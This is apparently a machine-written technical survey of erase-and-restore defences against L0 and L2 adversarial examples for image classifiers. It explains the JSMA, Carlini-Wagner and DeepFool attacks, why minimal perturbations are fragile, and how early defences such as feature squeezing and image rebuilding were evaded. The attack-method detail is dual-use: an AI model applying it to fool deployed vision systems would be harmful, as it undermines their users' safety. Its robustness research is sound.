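# Erase-and-restore defences against L0 and L2 adversarial examples

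## Background: how attackers keep a change to an image small

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network might label a picture "ship" when any person would call it a truck. Erase-and-restore defences try to undo the alteration. They delete some of the image's pixels, fill the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and then either classify the result or check whether the label has changed. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such system, AEPecker. *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore* (Zuo and Zeng, 2021) introduced another, Themis. Both systems exploit the way certain attacks keep their changes small.

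### Logits, margins and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel supplies one number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour pixel supplies three. Research in this field often uses three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and one widely used network takes them as inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

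The network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A last step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The margin is one class's logit minus a rival's. If "truck" scores 6 and "ship" scores 4, the margin is 2, and softmax makes "truck" about 7.4 times as probable as "ship". The decision boundary is the set of images for which the top two classes tie, so that the margin between them is zero. An attacker starts with an image on one side of the boundary and tries to reach the other side with a small change.

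Write x for the original image, δ for the perturbation (the difference between the altered image and the original) and C for the classifier's label. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. What remains open is the meaning of "size".

### Three ways to measure a change

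Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three widely used measures of the size of a change to an image. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose an attacker changes three pixels of an MNIST digit by +0.6, −0.3 and +0.2. The L0 size of the change is 3 and the L∞ size is 0.6. The squares sum to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.49, so the L2 size is 0.7. A second attacker could make a change of the same L2 size by altering all 784 pixels by 0.025 each, about six of the 255 steps between black and white.

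| Change to an MNIST image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three pixels, by +0.6, −0.3 and +0.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Every pixel, by 0.025 | 784 | 0.7 | 0.025 |

Two changes of equal L2 size can look nothing alike, and an attacker who minimises one measure may let another grow. L0 figures for colour images are not always comparable, because Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change, while some other work counts each changed value separately.

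### Four attacks

AEPecker and Themis defend against four attacks that appeared as preprints in 2015 and 2016 and at conferences in 2016 and 2017. Two of the attacks minimise the L0 size of the change to the image, and the other two minimise its L2 size.

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) is the oldest L0 attack of the four. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) first compute how fast each class's score would rise as each pixel gets brighter. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the score of the class the attacker wants, called the target class, and lowers the total score of the other classes. The saliency score of a useful pixel is the rise in the target's score times the fall in that total. All other pixels get a saliency score of zero.

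In practice very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and +0.1 for the others combined, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel passes alone, but the pair passes with sums of 4.5 and −5.9 and a score of about 26.6. The attack picks the highest-scoring pair, sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the list, recomputes the derivatives and chooses again. It stops when the network outputs the target label or when it reaches its pixel limit. The attack is called greedy because it never reverses a choice.

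Papernot and colleagues let their attack change up to 14.5% of an image's pixels, and it produced the chosen wrong label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST. The successful images differed from their originals in 4.02% of pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. The attack took pixels straight to full brightness because smaller steps meant altering more of them. They also noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered digits than in the normal ones.

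The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack replaces pixel-picking with continuous optimisation. "The label must be t" is an awkward condition for gradient descent, so Carlini and Wagner fold it into the quantity they minimise:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(R(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Here Zₜ is the logit of the target class and R is the highest logit among all the other classes. The first term penalizes distance from the original image, and the second penalizes any amount by which Zₜ is below R. Three details make the attack effective.

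- The loss uses logits and not probabilities. With the probability-based loss that earlier work favoured, the gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to get the search moving was then far too large later on, and the search stopped caring about distance. Across the seven loss functions that Carlini and Wagner tried, the best and the worst differed by a factor of three in the size of the change.
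- A change of variables keeps the image valid. The attack sets each pixel to ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh never leaves the range from −1 to 1, the pixel never leaves the range from 0 to 1.
- A search sets c. If c is too small, the image stays near its starting point and keeps its label; if it is too large, the change is bigger than it need be. The attack homes in on the smallest c that works. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

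Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack must round its result. The changes are so small that rounding can stop the image from fooling the classifier. If that happens, the attack adjusts one value at a time until the image fools the classifier again.

The confidence parameter κ, which matters a good deal for the defences, sets how far the target class must lead before the loss f stops falling. At κ = 0 the search gains nothing by going past a tie, so the finished image is barely across the boundary. At κ = 20 the search must continue until the target leads by 20 logits, which takes a larger change but makes the adversarial example sturdier. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples against one and tried them on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at around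 20. How demanding a given κ is depends on the scale of the logits, which varies between networks. A training method called defensive distillation raised the average sum of the absolute values of one network's logits from 5.8 to 482, so a κ of 1 went from a substantial requirement to almost none.

For the L0 size, gradient descent is no direct help, since a count of pixels does not change smoothly. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack gets round this by calling the L2 attack over and over:

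1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply the change it received by the gradient of f at that pixel. The product estimates how much that pixel's change contributed to fooling the network.
3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the pixels that remain, starting from the previous solution to save time.
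5. Stop when the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that worked.

JSMA starts with no altered pixels and adds them step by step, whereas this attack starts with the whole image and narrows down the set of pixels it changes. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the version of JSMA that also works on logits. On ImageNet it needed about 410 of 89,401 pixels, under half a percent. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because scoring every pair of values would take about 2³⁶ operations at each step.

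DeepFool, the fourth attack, comes from geometry. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a classifier with two classes whose score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and whose label depends on the sign of f. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to a flat surface is straight at it. The smallest change that gets there is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, then ‖w‖ = 5, the change is (−0.12, −0.16), and its length is 0.2.

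A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new position until the label flips. With many classes, it computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each other class (the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients) and moves toward the nearest one. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the attack stretches the total change by 2% to cross it. The result is often not the smallest possible change. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes had an average L2 size of 0.85, while their own attack, aimed at whichever wrong class was easiest, averaged 0.17. DeepFool is fast, though, because it needs only a handful of steps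 and has no constant to tune.

### What the attacker wants and knows

DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so it succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, by an amount that depends on the label. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack had to change 48 pixels when any wrong label counted, and 5,200 when the target was the class that the network ranked least likely.

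All four look for a small change that causes an error and stop roughly when they find one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) classes such attacks as minimal-norm attacks and distinguishes them from fixed-budget attacks, which look for the most damaging change up to a set size ε. The standard fixed-budget method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes PGD as starting at a random point within distance ε of the original image, then repeatedly stepping in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and bringing the image back within ε whenever it goes beyond. Because PGD doesn't stop at the decision boundary, it can push an image as deep into the wrong class as its budget allows, whereas DeepFool moves an image just across the boundary, even if both images end up with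 the same wrong label.

The four attacks are now a historical baseline, so a defence that stops them has passed an outdated test. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations under a common limit on computation and scored each out of 100 by how close it came to the smallest change that any of them had found. On CIFAR-10 the best L2 attack scored 92.9, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6 and 32.3, among the five worst. Carlini-Wagner L2 also missed the top five, though the limit of 2,000 passes through the network put it at a disadvantage, since its inventors ran it for far longer. A newer method called σ-zero led the L0 ranking with 98.4. Carlini and Wagner had already told designers of defences in 2017, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, not to rely on JSMA alone as a test.

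It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. An oblivious attacker targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat both. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against both kinds of attacker. Grosse and colleagues had built one of these detectors by retraining an MNIST network with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacker's images. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same L2 attack on the retrained network itself, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger. Most designers now report some adaptive test, but a weak one proves little. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defences, nearly all of which came with adaptive tests, and defeated every one.

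### Detecting, repairing and inpainting

Defences either detect adversarial images, so that the system can refuse them, or try to recover the right label by cleaning the image or strengthening the classifier. Detection is easier, but refusing an image is not always enough. A website can reject a suspicious upload, but a self-driving car still has to respond to a road sign that it refuses to classify.

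A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that detectors of the Grosse type had to flag 40% of normal images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that rate can be too high when few images are adversarial. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector that catches 99% of them at a false positive rate of 1% raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

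The repair step uses inpainting, a family of image-processing methods that reconstruct lost or damaged parts of a picture from the pixels around them. An inpainting algorithm takes the image and a mask, which is the set of pixels to treat as missing. The simplest version replaces each missing pixel with the average of its known neighbours. Suppose a patch of sky has values close to 0.7 and an attacker has changed one pixel in it to 1.0. If the mask covers that pixel, the algorithm ignores the attacker's value and averages the four neighbours. If these are 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, it writes 0.71. Inpainting does little damage to a normal image, because neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly resemble each other, though the filling gets worse as the gaps get larger. An altered pixel that the mask misses stays in the image, and if it borders a gap, its value also affects the filling.

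## Why the smallest changes are fragile

L0 and L2 attacks minimise different quantities, which gives them different weaknesses. An L0 attack changes as few pixels as possible, so it has to change each of them a lot. An L2 attack moves the image as short a distance as possible, so it ends just across the decision boundary, where a small disturbance can send the image back. A linear classifier is enough to derive both weaknesses, though real networks are not linear and the numbers are only an illustration.

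The margin between the true class and a given wrong class is positive while the true class leads. In a linear classifier, each pixel has a fixed weight wᵢ in this margin. Changing the pixel by δᵢ changes the margin by wᵢδᵢ, and the changes from different pixels add up.

### Few pixels, each changed a lot

Suppose the margin is 2.0. Pushing the most influential pixel to the end of its range reduces the margin by 0.9, the second pixel reduces it by 0.7, the third by 0.5, and every other pixel by 0.3. The attacker needs at least three pixels, because the top three take off 2.1 and the top two only 1.6. If each pixel can move only half as far, the top three take off 1.05 and each of the others 0.15, so the attacker needs seven more pixels, ten in total, to get past 2.0.

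The L0 size ignores how much each pixel changes, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping the changes small, and JSMA doesn't limit them. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack runs an L2 search on the pixels it keeps, which removes unnecessary amplitude. Here it can remove little, because the first two pixels still have to change by their full range and the third by 80% of its range. Zuo and colleagues observed the same large amplitudes in real L0 examples.

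L0 and L2 attacks sit towards opposite ends of a range. One can measure the size of a change by (Σ|δᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where q = 2 gives the L2 size and q = 1 gives the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) compares attacks between these two values. For q above 1, its attack repeatedly solves a linear problem like the one above, with every change capped at the end of the pixel's range. Below the cap, each change is proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(q − 1)), so a pixel with three times the weight of another gets three times the change at q = 2, nine times at q = 1.5, and 59,049 times at q = 1.1. At q = 1.1, the heavier pixel therefore reaches its cap while the lighter one hardly changes.

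Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks, which also tend to concentrate on a few values, need large amplitudes. They kept the L1 budget fixed, capped the change to any single value, and ran three attacks on several networks, 18 combinations in all. With caps of at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success. The largest change fell by a median 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. The attack has to search under the cap from the start, because clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88 percentage points. High amplitude therefore results from changing few pixels, and an attacker willing to change more can mostly do without it.

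### Short distances, just across the boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every pixel in proportion to its weight, rather than changing only a few. This moves the image in a straight line to the boundary, which is the path DeepFool follows. When the boundary is curved, the shortest perturbation still meets it at a right angle, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) points out.

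Let m be the margin of the original image and κ the lead that the attack demands for the wrong class. The attack must shift the margin by m + κ, from m down to −κ. Now erase a random share p of the pixels, and suppose that restoration removes the perturbation there completely. On average this undoes a share p of the shift, and the margin becomes

−κ + p(m + κ).

The true class is back in the lead when this is positive, that is, when

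κ < pm / (1 − p).

With m = 9 and p = 0.1, the threshold is κ = 1. At κ = 0, erasing a tenth of the pixels recovers 0.9 of the 9 units of margin, so the true class leads by 0.9. DeepFool's 2% overshoot gives κ = 0.18, well below the threshold. At κ = 5, the attack has shifted the margin by 14 and erasure recovers 1.4, so the wrong class still leads by 3.6. Zuo and Zeng found that erasing and restoring 5% to 15% of the pixels left few Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks working, but they tested κ only at 0, 0.4 and 1.0.

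An adversarial example needs only a little extra distance to survive erasure. The attacker needs (1 − p)(m + κ) to be at least m, and since distance is proportional to the shift, the perturbation has to be 1/(1 − p) times as long as the minimum. For p = 0.1 that is about 11% more distance. At that length the example only just reaches the decision boundary on average, so it survives roughly half of the masks, and surviving more of them takes a somewhat longer perturbation. An attacker who knew the mask in advance could put the whole change on the 90% of pixels that stay, which requires only 1/√(1 − p) times the minimum distance, or about 5% more. Keeping the mask secret therefore roughly doubles the small extra distance the attacker needs.

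### Restoration error, and why normal images survive it

Inpainting does not recover the original pixels exactly. The error adds a random amount to the margin of every image, adversarial or not. Suppose this amount follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Image | Margin before erasure | Average margin after | Chance that the true class leads after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
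| Adversarial, κ = 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 96% |
| Adversarial, κ = 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.54 | 86% |
| Adversarial, κ = 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Adversarial, κ = 2 | −2 | −0.9 | 4% |
| Normal, typical | 9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| Normal, ambiguous | 1 | 1 | 98% |

Restoration error alone would flip about half of the adversarial examples that sit exactly on a decision boundary, even if restoration removed none of the perturbation. A typical normal image is 18 standard deviations of that error away from a boundary, so false alarms come from ambiguous normal images that are close to one.

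A rough calculation supports a standard deviation of 0.5 for the shift in the margin. Consider a CIFAR-10 image and a network that an attacker can fool with a perturbation of L2 size 0.17, the average that Carlini and Wagner reported for the easiest wrong class. Erasing a tenth of the pixels removes about 307 values. If inpainting misses each by 0.03, about 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, the error has an L2 size of 0.53, three times that of the attack. This error would shift the margin by 28 if it pointed straight at the boundary, but there is no reason to expect that. A random direction among d = 3,072 values has a component of only about 1/√d, or 1/55, along any particular line, so the shift is typically about 0.5.

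Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) quantified this gap between random and adversarial noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of k dimensions needs a perturbation √(d/k) times the minimum length. Both results also hold for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They tested the second formula on four networks using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. For subspaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of the full dimension d, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The same formula with k = 0.9d gives the 5% increase in perturbation length for a known mask.

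Inpainting error, however, is not purely random, because it concentrates at edges and in fine texture, where neighbouring pixels are poor guides. A network may depend on those details. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to correlated noise, where the protective factor depends on how much of the noise falls along the classifier's weights. If the two line up, the factor can be well below √d, so the quality of restoration matters for robustness as well as appearance.

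In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) tested erasure without restoration by blacking out the most suspicious pixels of adversarial examples. Blacking out 5% of the pixels cut DeepFool's success rate from 100% to 63.7%, but blacking out 10% brought it back up to 78%, because the image had lost too much of what the network needed.

### Why random masks suit dense changes

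Erasing a share p of the pixels undoes a share p of the attack on average, however the attacker has spread it. The amount undone varies more from mask to mask when fewer pixels carry the attack. With p = 0.1, nearly every mask undoes between 8% and 12% of an attack spread equally over 784 pixels, but most masks undo none of an attack confined to three pixels.

If a mask erases each pixel independently with probability p, the chance that it hits at least one of n changed pixels is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, this is 27% for 3 changed pixels and 88% for 20. If an attack changes the fewest pixels possible, accurately restoring just one of them defeats it. If a three-pixel attack still worked with one pixel back at its original value, the attacker could have changed only two. Greedy attacks such as JSMA don't reach this minimum, so they may still work after some of their changed pixels are restored.

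Repeating the procedure helps detection more than repair. With ten independent masks, the chance that at least one hits any of the three pixels is 96%. But about 73% of the masks still miss all three, so a majority vote over the ten restored images would usually return the wrong label. A detector could raise an alarm whenever any restored image changes its label, but each extra mask also increases the chance of a false alarm on a normal image. Raising p is also impractical, since a single mask would have to erase 54% of the image to have a 90% chance of hitting at least one of the three pixels. Against very sparse changes, it makes more sense to look for the altered pixels, since they tend to stand out by their amplitude.

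The quality of the filling has the opposite effect. An isolated altered pixel usually has clean neighbours, so inpainting replaces it well. A dense L2 perturbation alters the neighbours too, so inpainting brings some of the perturbation back. If restoration removes only 70% of the perturbation under the mask, the effective erased share drops from 0.10 to 0.07 and the threshold in the example falls from κ = 1 to about 0.68. A smooth perturbation, which changes adjacent pixels in the same direction, would survive better than a speckled one.

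### Real boundaries curve, mostly in the defender's favour

If the boundary is flat, random noise around an adversarial example just beyond it should restore the true label in slightly fewer than half of the trials. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, made nine Carlini-Wagner examples from an MNIST image of a 0, one for each wrong digit, and sampled 10,000 random points in a small cube around each. The classifier labelled most of the points 0. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions and found that a small step in nearly every direction from a κ = 0 example led back to the original class.

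That cannot happen at a flat boundary, so the true class's region must bend around the adversarial example. The bend can be slight, because noise has only a tiny component straight across the boundary but also has components in thousands of other directions, and the effects of a slight curve in all of them add up. This is how boundaries can look almost flat in the two-dimensional slices that Fawzi and colleagues plotted and still behave differently from flat ones under noise.

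*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect using persistence, the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the image's label. Along a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version labelled "indigo bunting", persistence dropped abruptly where the label changed. If the boundary were flat, persistence would have been about the same at equal distances on either side. Erasure should therefore work somewhat better on real L2 examples than the linear formula suggests.

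The simplest networks in the data are the exception. On MNIST, a single-layer network with strong regularisation had an average persistence of 1.92 for normal images and 12.22 for adversarial ones. Attacks on such networks needed such large changes that the adversarial images were more stable than real digits. With the largest convolutional network, normal images were more persistent, averaging 0.79 compared with 0.09 for adversarial ones.

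### Input sensitivity

Li and colleagues looked for the same weakness without adding noise or erasing anything. They compute the network's loss on an image, using the label the network predicts, and measure the L2 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. They call this norm the input sensitivity.

With two classes and a linear classifier, the sensitivity equals ‖w‖ / (1 + e^lead), where "lead" is the winning class's lead. A normal image with a lead of 9 has a sensitivity of 0.00012‖w‖. An adversarial example at κ = 0 has a sensitivity of 0.5‖w‖, about 4,000 times as much. At κ = 9 the adversarial example matches the normal image, and at higher κ it is less sensitive. For deep networks, Li and colleagues derive a similar dependence on the distance to the boundary in the network's last layer. They don't account for how the gradients of the logits vary from image to image, so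 this dependence is a tendency that may not hold for every image.

The tendency is strong in practice. Li and colleagues trained a detector on these gradients and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random normal image. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner L2 and a faster L2 attack called DDN. For PGD, which limits the L∞ size of the change, it was 0.86 when the attack could aim for any wrong label and only 0.64 when it had to produce a chosen one. A second detector that used the raw pixels scored perfectly on PGD but at chance level on the L2 attacks, so they combined the two.

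Li and colleagues' tests with an attacker who knew about the defence are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks beat the combined defence 32% of the time, but targeted DDN attacks beat it every time. Since both attacks look for a small L2 change, the 32% reflects how well the Carlini-Wagner attack ran more than how well the defence works. Evading the defence raised DDN's average L2 size from 0.45 to 0.618, or 37%. They don't count this as a real success because the noise was visible and the attack took 40 hours for 10,000 images. But 40 hours is about 14 seconds per image, and an L2 size of 0.618 spread evenly over 3,072 values is under 3 brightness steps each. They have a better case on MNIST, where untargeted DDN succeeded 94% of the time but its L2 size rose from 0.787 to 10.252, which is enough to spoil a digit.

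### Every small change, or only the smallest?

Li and colleagues present the sensitivity as a property of L2 examples. But all three of their L2 attacks look for the minimum perturbation, and both of their L∞ attacks use a fixed budget, so the comparison changes both the norm and the stopping rule. In the linear model, sensitivity depends only on the final lead, so an L∞ attack that stopped at the boundary would be as sensitive as a minimal L2 attack, and a large fixed budget would make an L2 attack less sensitive. A perturbation t times as long as the minimum survives erasure on average when t(1 − p) is greater than 1. At twice the minimum, the defender would have to erase more than half of the image to defeat the attack on average.

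In real networks, some fragility remains even when an attack goes further than the smallest change. Bell and colleagues found that PGD examples on VGG16, an ImageNet network, had an average persistence of 0.0012, compared with 0.0145 for normal images. Evidently, an example can have a large lead in logits and still be close to the boundary, because PGD can raise the wrong logit steeply within a small region. An example can therefore have both low input sensitivity and low persistence.

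Defenders may not be able to rely on the fragility that remains. In tests by He and colleagues, Cao and Gong's defence, which takes a majority vote over random points around the image, recovered the right label for 95% of κ = 0 examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. For examples from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed size, it recovered the right label for 16% on both datasets. The same researchers then ran an L2 attack that had to fool the network at several noisy copies of the image as well as at the image itself, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. This attack's L2 distance from the original image was 2.2 times that of the κ = 0 attack on MNIST and 37% greater on CIFAR-10. Both increases are well above the 11% in the linear example, but on CIFAR-10 the root-mean-square change per value rose only from 0.82 to 1.13 of the 255 brightness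 steps.

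## 2017 to 2018: the first defences that rebuilt the image, and their defeat

In 2017 and early 2018, before AEPecker and Themis, several groups proposed defences that exploited this fragility by blurring images, dropping pixels and rebuilding them, or swapping pixels and denoising the result. These defences did well against attackers who ignored them. Some of their designers argued that attackers who knew about the defence would struggle too, because the repair step was random and gave no usable gradient. In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around both obstacles.

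### Feature squeezing

An 8-bit pixel can take 256 values, far more than a classifier needs to recognise a digit, and an attacker can use the extra values to hide a change. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) therefore simplify the image, which they call squeezing. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and several squeezed copies, and flags the original as adversarial if the predictions differ too much.

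One way to squeeze an image is to cut its bit depth, the number of bits that store each value. For a depth of i bits, the detector multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest integer and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. At one bit, every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes black or white, which erases an attacker's change from 0.1 to 0.4 but not one from 0.1 to 1.0. With this one-bit reduction, the network misclassified every Carlini-Wagner L0 example but labelled 83% or 66% of the L2 examples correctly, depending on the target class.

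Xu and colleagues used a median filter against sparse changes. The filter moves a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the window's median value. A lone altered pixel is usually the brightest or darkest in its window, so its value disappears. On CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 filter raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner L0 examples from zero to 85–88%, and on the L2 attacks from at most 2% to 83–87%. But the filter has no mask marking the altered pixels, so it also changes unaltered ones, and accuracy on normal images fell from 94.8% to 89.3%. A detector can avoid this loss by keeping the label of the original image whenever it raises no alarm.

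The detector measures disagreement by adding the absolute differences between two lists of class probabilities. The sum ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete confidence in different classes. The detector compares the highest sum among the squeezed copies with a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that at most 5% of a sample of normal images exceeded it. On MNIST, the detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples with a false positive rate of 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 84.5% with a false positive rate of 4.9%, and on ImageNet, it caught 85.9% with a false positive rate of 8.3%.

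These averages hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, but only 55% from the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) and 21% from the fast gradient sign method. All three attacks keep the L∞ size small, so the choice of norm can't explain the gap. The stopping rule is a better explanation, since the two poorly detected attacks are fixed-budget attacks and the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimal-norm one. This agrees with the linear model, although the comparison isn't clean because only the Carlini-Wagner attack had to produce a chosen label. Xu and colleagues suspected instead that the poorly detected attacks make larger changes, but the basic iterative method's changes were smaller in L∞ size, averaging 0.008 compared with 0.012 to 0.014 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

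### Dropping half the pixels and rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, came much closer to what Themis would do. One of their methods keeps a random half of the pixels, discards the rest, and looks for the simplest image that agrees with what it kept. Let M be a mask with a 1 for each kept value and a 0 for each dropped one. The rebuilt image is the z that solves

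minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here x is the incoming image, which may be adversarial, and ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. (The published formula prints 1 − M in place of M, which contradicts the description that goes with it.) The first term measures how far z strays from x at the kept positions. It ignores the dropped positions, so the attacker's values there have no influence. TV is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring rows and columns differ:

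TV(z) = Σ ‖rowᵢ − rowᵢ₋₁‖₂ + Σ ‖columnⱼ − columnⱼ₋₁‖₂,

with one such sum for each colour channel. The constant λ determines how much fidelity the method gives up for smoothness. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.03.

If a strip of three pixels has values of 0.70 and 0.72 at its ends and the mask drops the middle pixel, any middle value between 0.70 and 0.72 gives the strip a total variation of 0.02. If the attacker had set the middle pixel to 1.0, keeping that value would give 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58, so the minimisation does not restore it. The total variation term can also change the kept pixels, because the first term penalises differences from x but doesn't forbid them. The method can therefore smooth away some of the perturbation in the kept pixels, which ordinary inpainting leaves unchanged.

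In the linear model, dropping half the values (p = 0.5) puts the threshold at κ = m, so with perfect restoration an attack would have to push the wrong class as far ahead as the true class was at the start. But nobody can restore half an image perfectly. Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50, an ImageNet network that labels 76% of normal photographs correctly. Even after they retrained it on rebuilt images, it labelled only 66.3% correctly.

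They then attacked the retrained network with perturbations whose L2 norm was 6% of the image's. The attacker knew the network but not that the defender would rebuild the image. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a different network trained partly on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | Accuracy with rebuilding | Accuracy with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
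| None | 66.3% | 80.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31.4% | 69.2% |
| Same method, iterated | 41.0% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 48.4% | 22.2% |

The Carlini-Wagner figure is more impressive than it looks because Guo and colleagues ran the attack at κ = 0 and then enlarged the perturbation to the 6% size, so the examples were not near-ties. Accuracy under attack was between 70% and 72% in an easier setting for the defender, who combined several repair methods with a different network while the attacker targeted an ordinary ResNet-50.

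Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of their best methods to non-differentiability and randomness. An attacker can compute gradients through a median filter and so attack the filter and the network together, but total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem for every image, which is hard to differentiate. And because the mask is random, the attacker has to find one perturbation that works for a whole range of rebuilt images. They concluded that a strong defence of this type should have both properties, and they thought randomness particularly important. Their experiments could not test whether this holds against informed attackers, because none of their attackers knew about the rebuilding.

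### Swapping pixels, and masking every pixel in turn

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, damaged the image far less. Their method picks a random pixel, overwrites it with another random pixel from a small window around it, and repeats this about 100 times, which changes about 0.1% of a 299 × 299 image. A heat map taken from the network estimates where the object is, and the method replaces a pixel less often if it is more likely to belong to the object. An attack changes the most probable class but tends to leave the next most probable classes unchanged, so the method averages the heat maps of the top five classes.

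The method then denoises the image using a wavelet transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of patterns at different scales and positions, each with a coefficient for its strength. It sets coefficients with a magnitude below a threshold T to zero, moves the rest towards zero by T, and turns the result back into an image. This removes faint patterns, which are more likely to be noise.

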